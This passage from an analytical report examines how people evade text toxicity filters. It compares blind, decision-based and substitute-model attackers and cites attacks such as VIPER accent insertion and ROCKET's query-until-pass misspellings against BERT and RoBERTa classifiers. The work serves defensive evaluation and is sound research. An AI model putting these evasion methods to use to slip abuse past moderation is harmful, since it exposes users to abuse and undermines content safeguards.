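Someone unaware of any filter may still change the spelling of a word. Ye and colleagues, in their instructions to crowdworkers, list three reasons for doing so: avoiding a filter, catching the eye and joining in a meme. A writer who stretches one word for emphasis won't get past the toy filter, but one who alters two words may get past it by chance. If the message passes, the writer has no reason to think the spelling helped.

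A poster who suspects a filter but doesn't know which one can alter every word that looks risky. That always works on the toy filter, but results on real classifiers depend on details that the poster can't see. Le and colleagues ran VIPER, which in their version adds accents to letters, against two classifiers on three collections of abusive text. It succeeded on at least 99% of texts against RoBERTa and on at most 13% against BERT. Their version of BERT strips accents before it classifies a text. When they added the same simple step to RoBERTa, as a platform could, VIPER's success rate fell to between 5% and 17%.

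Someone who learns from removals is like a decision-based attacker, but sees far fewer decisions and is less sure what caused each one. Arpit Sharma, who makes political videos, told the Hindustan Times that Instagram had removed two of them after he criticised a politician. He now edits his scripts with takedowns in mind and keeps his hashtags general. But a classifier may have had no part in the removals, because Indian law also allows the government to order platforms to block content. A poster who blames the filter for a government order, or for an organised campaign of complaints, will learn to avoid words that did not trigger the filter.

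Finally, a person can copy how others in their community write. That person may never have had a post removed and may not know why the others write that way.

### How groups learn what no member has tested

Copying works because successful posts stay visible and removed ones disappear. Suppose 28 members of a group post the toy message, each with a different pair of words altered, and the filter removes 25 of the posts. The three that remain have A altered together with B, C or D. A newcomer who copies any of them will get through on the first attempt, without having seen any removals.

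No member needed to run an attack or keep records. Each made one post and received at most one flag, so a rule that suspends an account at its fifth flag would not stop any of them. Together they have tested every pair, and anyone can learn the result by reading the posts that survived.

Members also pass on mistakes. If each member alters three words of a post, there are 56 possible versions, and the filter lets 16 through. Twelve of those alter a word that adds nothing to the score. A newcomer who copies one of these 16 versions at random will probably learn a useless change along with the useful ones, and the filter's decision won't reveal the mistake because the post still gets through.

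People sometimes teach these habits directly. For VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe analysed comments on a widely viewed TikTok video. Some commenters used coded language to welcome others to their group, and some explained how to use it correctly. Because the study covers only one video, it doesn't show how common such teaching is.

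A coded word may begin unconnected to a filter. The linguist Adam Aleksic told the Illinois public broadcaster WILL that one of the best-known coded words, a substitute for words about killing and suicide, started in a 2013 Spider-Man meme and reappeared in a 2018 meme about Roblox. A mental-health community on TikTok later adopted it because members needed a way to tell their stories and share resources. It became part of how people in that community speak, so a new member could learn it as ordinary vocabulary.

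Shared knowledge goes out of date when platforms change their filters. In 2022, Ye and colleagues resubmitted four altered sentences that earlier studies had used to fool Perspective. Their scores had risen from 0.07–0.27 in the original tests to 0.55–0.88, so a website with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged all four. A group that keeps posting will notice such a change when its members' posts start to disappear, but someone following an old list of tips won't know about it.

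A person who copies a habit that others have tested is query-free, because they get no output from the filter themselves. Strictly speaking, they are not blind, because the habit contains information about the filter that other people learned by posting.

### When a respelling is an attack

A message can be an adversarial example even if its writer stretched a word only for fun, because the term depends only on the message's effect on the classifier. It is an attack only if someone wants the classifier to fail. That intent hardly matters when a platform measures how much abuse its filter misses, but it is very important when the platform decides how to treat the writer. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content, after a warning, and to consider the user's intention where they can identify it.

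Respelling to express identity is harder to categorize. *Stronger Together* (2025) links algospeak to ordinary language variation and change, and treats dog whistles separately. A dog whistle is coded political language that appeals to one group without provoking another. Its users hide the meaning from people, whether or not a classifier also processes the message. Outsiders who take the words literally read the message differently from the group, so whether it counts as an adversarial example depends on whose reading sets the correct label. The same word can be used to hide meaning from people and to evade a classifier, and the word alone doesn't show which purpose the user had.

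A doctor may respell a medical term to get her video past a filter that flagged it. If the video was within the platform's rules, the flag was a mistake, and the new spelling leads the filter to the correct verdict. Her text is then not an adversarial example, even though she means to get round the filter, and the usual attack success rate would leave it out. If the rules restrict the subject, the flag was correct and the same respelling counts as a successful attack.

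## Is the blind attacker the most realistic one?

Keller and colleagues say that blind attackers are "arguably" the most realistic, for example in discussion forums and other social media, because users may not know which model a platform uses to censor toxic comments and may lack "(large-scale) direct access to model predictions". The words "large-scale" and "direct" allow for users who see a little of the filter's output, or see it indirectly.

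Keller's team describes someone who knows that a platform screens comments but not how. A more extreme case is a person who doesn't know that any filter exists and so has no reason to disguise anything. Most of their abuse reaches the filter unaltered. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) praise the developers of FlowLens, a system that identifies websites from network traffic, for testing it on this kind of person before testing it on attackers who knew more. The equivalent test for a toxicity filter is to measure the share of undisguised abuse it catches.

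### Does ignorance of the model make an attacker blind?

The first reason rules out white-box attacks, but it doesn't distinguish blind attackers from other black-box attackers, because an attacker can also use TextFooler and LBA without knowing which model is the target.

The argument therefore depends on the second reason. Without large-scale access, nobody can run an attack that needs hundreds of queries. But a poster whose comment disappears has still seen a decision, even if it came late and its cause is uncertain.

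Seeing a single verdict can help an attacker a lot. Suppose a poster recognises A, B, C and D as the suspicious words in the toy message and wants to alter only two of them. The first attempt has a 50% chance of passing. If the platform removes it, the poster can restore those two words and alter the other two. This always works, because the pairs that pass are the three containing A, and if the first pair failed, A must be in the second. A poster who couldn't see the verdict could still send both versions, but wouldn't know whether the second was necessary.

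The term "blind" also describes a single attempt better than it describes a person. A newcomer's first comment may be blind, but after two removals they have some feedback. Together, the two reasons suggest that the most realistic attacker doesn't know the classifier and gets a handful of slow, uncertain verdicts. Most experiments instead give the attacker either no verdicts or hundreds of clear ones.

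### The case for other attackers

Eger and Benz reach a view close to Keller's by considering which edits people are likely to make. They call word substitution and paraphrasing implausible for spammers and social media users, who would need to know the training data or the model's inner workings, or have unlimited access to its predictions, to find good replacements. They would also need resources such as dictionaries or word embeddings. Eger and Benz expect ordinary users to insert symbols, mistype words or spell them by sound instead.

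This is a good argument against the idea that a user would search 50 synonyms per word for the one that changes the verdict. It is a weaker argument against word substitution in general, because people can think of euphemisms without an embedding, and many of the coded words in algospeak are such substitutions. Misspellings can also depend on access to the classifier, since TextBugger used Perspective's scores to choose them. The argument therefore applies more to what attackers change than to what they can see.

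Zang and colleagues argue that most blind attacks succeed too rarely because the attacker knows nothing about the model. They also say that character changes are easy to repel and that paraphrases may change a text's correct label. They consider score- and decision-based attacks better suited to real situations, once they need fewer queries, because they require only the model's output.

Their objection is about how well blind attacks work, not how many people use them, and a method that fails nine times in ten can still be the most common one. Their point about character changes has also become weaker, because they relied on the word-recognition network by Pruthi's team, which did poorly when Keller and colleagues tested it.

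Researchers who design decision-based attacks usually compare them with score-based ones. Guo and colleagues call their decision-based setting more practical because most real-world services don't return confidence scores. Perspective did return them, but even if Guo and colleagues are right about other services, their argument only shows that decisions are a more realistic assumption than scores. It doesn't show that people who post see decisions rather than nothing, because users of a service that answers every request learn more than people typing into a comment box.

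### An attack modelled on ordinary users

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) starts with someone trying to get an offensive message past a filter. This person sees only whether the message passed. They want readers to understand the message, so it doesn't matter if readers notice the odd spelling.

Other researchers set stricter conditions. Guo and colleagues, for example, say that adversarial texts must be imperceptible to humans. Chen and colleagues care most about fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and saving queries and computing time, and less about keeping changes small and grammar correct. They accept, though, that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally.

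They also see little use for score-based attacks, arguing that someone attacking a real filter sees only decisions, while a developer testing their own model can use its gradients. They overlook services that return scores, such as Perspective.

Chen's team wrote an attack called ROCKET to imitate ordinary users. Five of its rules alter characters within a word, and a sixth adds distracting words. The researchers drew the rules from real users' texts, experienced practitioners, earlier papers, reports of competitions and their own intuition. ROCKET first adds the distracting words, then alters other words at random and submits the results until the classifier's decision changes or the attack reaches a limit.

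In a comparison with earlier attacks on a BERT classifier, every attack could see only the classifier's decisions. Human judges rated how well the altered toxic texts kept their harmful meaning, from 0 to 2.

| Attack | Tweets: success, average queries | Wikipedia comments: success, average queries | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4%, 78 | 12.5%, 202 | 0.87 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 56.8%, 139 | 40.4%, 451 | 0.35 |
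| Swarm attack | 66.9%, 233 | 51.9%, 539 | 0.69 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 85.4%, 22 | 57.6%, 46 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4%, 19 | 64.2%, 79 | 1.98 |

TextFooler normally uses scores to rank words, so its low success rate here is weak evidence of how well it works with them. DeepWordBug beat ROCKET on tweets, but ROCKET's texts kept their meaning far better than those of any other attack in the table. On spam, ROCKET succeeded on only 1.1% of messages in one email collection and 6.5% in another. The victim in all these tests was a single model from 2018.

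These results support Eger and Benz's view of what attackers change, since simple misspellings preserved the meaning best. But ROCKET is a decision-based attack that averages 19 queries per tweet. Every query before the last is flagged, so it would soon pass Facebook's limit of seven violations. A blind poster could use the same six rules but would have to choose one version without testing it, and so would usually succeed less often.

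### What security researchers found

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al.), written partly by researchers at Meta and the security company Norton, looks for evidence of adversarial examples outside the laboratory. In August 2022, a search of a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The small number of reports is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a message that evades a filter may go unnoticed. The paper therefore also examines three cases in detail.

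The first was Facebook's defence against spam, which had four layers:

1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots.
2. The access layer looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The activity layer looks for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users.
4. The application layer examines content, for example with a hate-speech classifier.

Most attacks in the research literature target only the last layer. On Facebook, the first layer would block a program that submitted many versions of a post in quick succession. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible, and the platform may respond to the same post in different ways, such as removing it, banning the account, asking the user to prove they are human, or waiting. Apruzzese and colleagues call such systems "invisible" because users may not know whether anything happened, when or why it happened, or what changed.

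This strongly supports Keller's second reason, but the spammer isn't blind. He knows that a detector exists, notices when it blocks him and tries other strategies. The example also concerns spam, which people send in bulk. If the first three layers work well, most violations that reach the content classifiers are small in scale and come from real users, who have less reason to experiment.

The second case concerned phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, a security company's detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages associated with 40 frequently imitated sites. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 possible adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods, such as blurring, cropping or removing a company's logo, some of them decades old. The researchers concluded that the attackers probably hadn't used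 gradient calculations to make the pages, but said that nobody could be certain without asking them.

Their sample leaves out pages the detector confidently accepted, so the most successful attacks may be missing. A finished page also doesn't show how many versions came before it. An attacker could subscribe to the company's product and wait to see whether a page reached its blocklist, so even a simple blurred logo could have been chosen after several verdicts. The case is better evidence against gradient-based attacks than for blind ones.

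The third case was a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Contestants saw each detector's estimated probability of phishing and had to bring it below 0.1. Four teams succeeded on every page against every detector.

| Place | Queries | Last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 42 |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 12 |
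| 4th | 9,982 | – |

The number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, especially when the attacker replaces queries with thought. The two winners used their knowledge of web pages to save queries, and they spent part of their time deliberately waiting to see how their rivals did. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished a month earlier. The team in second place made 343 queries, and the fourth-placed team automated its queries, which probably took little human effort.

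In a talk about this work, Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) recall industry participants at a seminar saying, "Real attackers guess". But an attacker who guesses isn't necessarily blind, because they may still check whether the last guess worked.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, describes simple blind changes as the most practical attacks. One reason it gives for doubting more elaborate attacks is that outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query such detectors. That reason doesn't apply to social media, where anyone with an account can post and see what happens.

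Apruzzese and colleagues also warn against assuming that an attacker has very little access but uses sophisticated methods when a simpler one would achieve the same goal. A blind attacker who respells an insult and posts it is plausible, but one who trains eight substitute models to send a single rude comment is much less so.

Attacks that use feedback may look stronger in papers than they are in practice. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* cites studies reporting success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers. It finds such attacks less effective against commercial cloud services and attributes the difference to common mistakes in the experiments.

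### Three meanings of "realistic"

Calling an attacker realistic can mean that many people attack this way, that such attackers do much of the harm, or that a careful defender should prepare for them. The researchers above didn't count how many posters have each kind of access, so the following figures are invented.

Suppose 1,000 people each send one abusive post. 950 of them are blind attackers, 40 have learned from the classifier's decisions, and 10 have practised on a substitute model. The last column shows what happens if those 10 people post a hundred times as much.

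| Attacker | Posts | Success rate | Posts that pass | Posts that pass if the last group posts 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 950 | 10% | 95 | 95 |
| Decision-based | 40 | 60% | 24 | 24 |
| Substitute-based | 10 | 80% | 8 | 800 |
| Total | 1,000 | – | 127 | 919 |

In the first case, blind attackers are the most common. They send 95% of the posts and 75% of those that pass, although their method has the lowest success rate. Keller's claim and Zang's objection can therefore both be true of the same platform.

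In the second case, the ten people with substitutes send 1,000 posts and account for 87% of the abuse that passes. Blind attackers still make up 95% of the people but send only 48% of the posts, so which attacker is most common depends on whether one counts people or posts. The ten would get more abuse through than the blind group even if they posted only twelve times as much, rather than a hundred, because 96 of their posts would then pass.

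The number of posts is only a rough measure of harm. A fraudulent advertisement may reach thousands of people, while a threat may reach one person and frighten them badly. A platform would have to weight posts by their audience and severity to decide which group does the most harm.

The two cases need different defences. Halving the success rate of blind attacks would stop about 48 posts in either case, while halving that of substitute-based attacks would stop four posts in the first case and 400 in the second.

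The worst case doesn't depend on these proportions. An attacker with a copy of the platform's classifier and full details of its defences may not be among the 1,000 people. Security researchers still test against such attackers, because secrecy may not last and nobody can rule out a more capable attacker in future. But companies have limited money, and Apruzzese and colleagues consider it reasonable for them to deal with more common threats first.

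Attackers can also change methods when a defence works. Suppose the platform adds a spelling repair that stops all 95 successful blind posts. If 100 of the blind attackers then start learning from removals and succeed 60% of the time, 60 of their posts pass, and the repair has prevented only 35 abusive posts.

### Choosing a threat model for a test

Each meaning of "realistic" needs a different test. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating how likely an attack is by comparing its benefit to the attacker with the resources it requires. A defender can then use that likelihood and the possible damage to decide whether a countermeasure is worthwhile.

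| Question | Attacker in the test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| How much abuse gets through now? | Real posters, or one blind version per message | Share of abusive posts missed |
| Who could do the most harm? | People with the platform's actual feedback, and substitutes | Harmful posts delivered, weighted by audience and severity |
| What is the worst that could happen? | Someone who knows the model and its defences | Share of messages with any readable version that passes |

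To answer the first question, a platform needs a random sample of everything people post, including posts that its filter passed. Moderators can label the sample, and the platform can then count the abuse that its filter missed at the threshold it uses. The sample should include undisguised abuse, because many posters don't try to hide it. It should also include harmless posts with unusual spellings, because a filter could catch every respelled insult by flagging every respelled word.

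Outside researchers usually lack such a sample. They can use respellings collected from real posts, but they should choose the changes before seeing the filter's output and test only one altered version of each message. They should also count only errors that help the attacker, unlike the benchmark by Eger and Benz.

A test of harm should give attackers the same feedback as the platform. An attacker might be limited to ten posts a day, wait hours for a removal notice and lose the account at the seventh flag. Some notices should result from other users' complaints, so that the attacker sometimes draws the wrong conclusion about the classifier. The test should allow substitute models and several accounts, and include the platform's checks on accounts and automation, which may stop a campaign before much of it reaches the classifier. Researchers should record hours of human work as well as the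 number of queries.

To test the worst case, the tester should know the model, the threshold and every defence, and design the attack to beat those defences. A defence can look stronger than it is when tested with existing attacks, as Sample Shielding showed. The tester also needs a limit on how far the text may change. Chen and colleagues would allow errors in spelling and grammar, so the limit should depend on whether people still understand the abuse. If a filter withstands every readable change this tester can find, it should also withstand blind attackers restricted to the same changes. Withstanding blind attackers doesn't guarantee that a filter will withstand better-informed ones, as the repeated attempts against Laya showed.

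The term "black-box" is not enough to describe any test. Apruzzese and colleagues found that some papers used it for attackers with no knowledge of the model and no similar data, while others used it for attackers who had ready-made models for the same task. They recommend stating what the attacker knows about each part of the system and exactly what output the attacker sees.

For the toy filter, a full description might be that the attacker wants strangers to understand the message, knows that a filter exists and can tell which four words look abusive. The attacker can send five posts from one account, and the platform reports within a day whether its filter removed each one. This attacker gets the message through in at most two posts, altering only two words.
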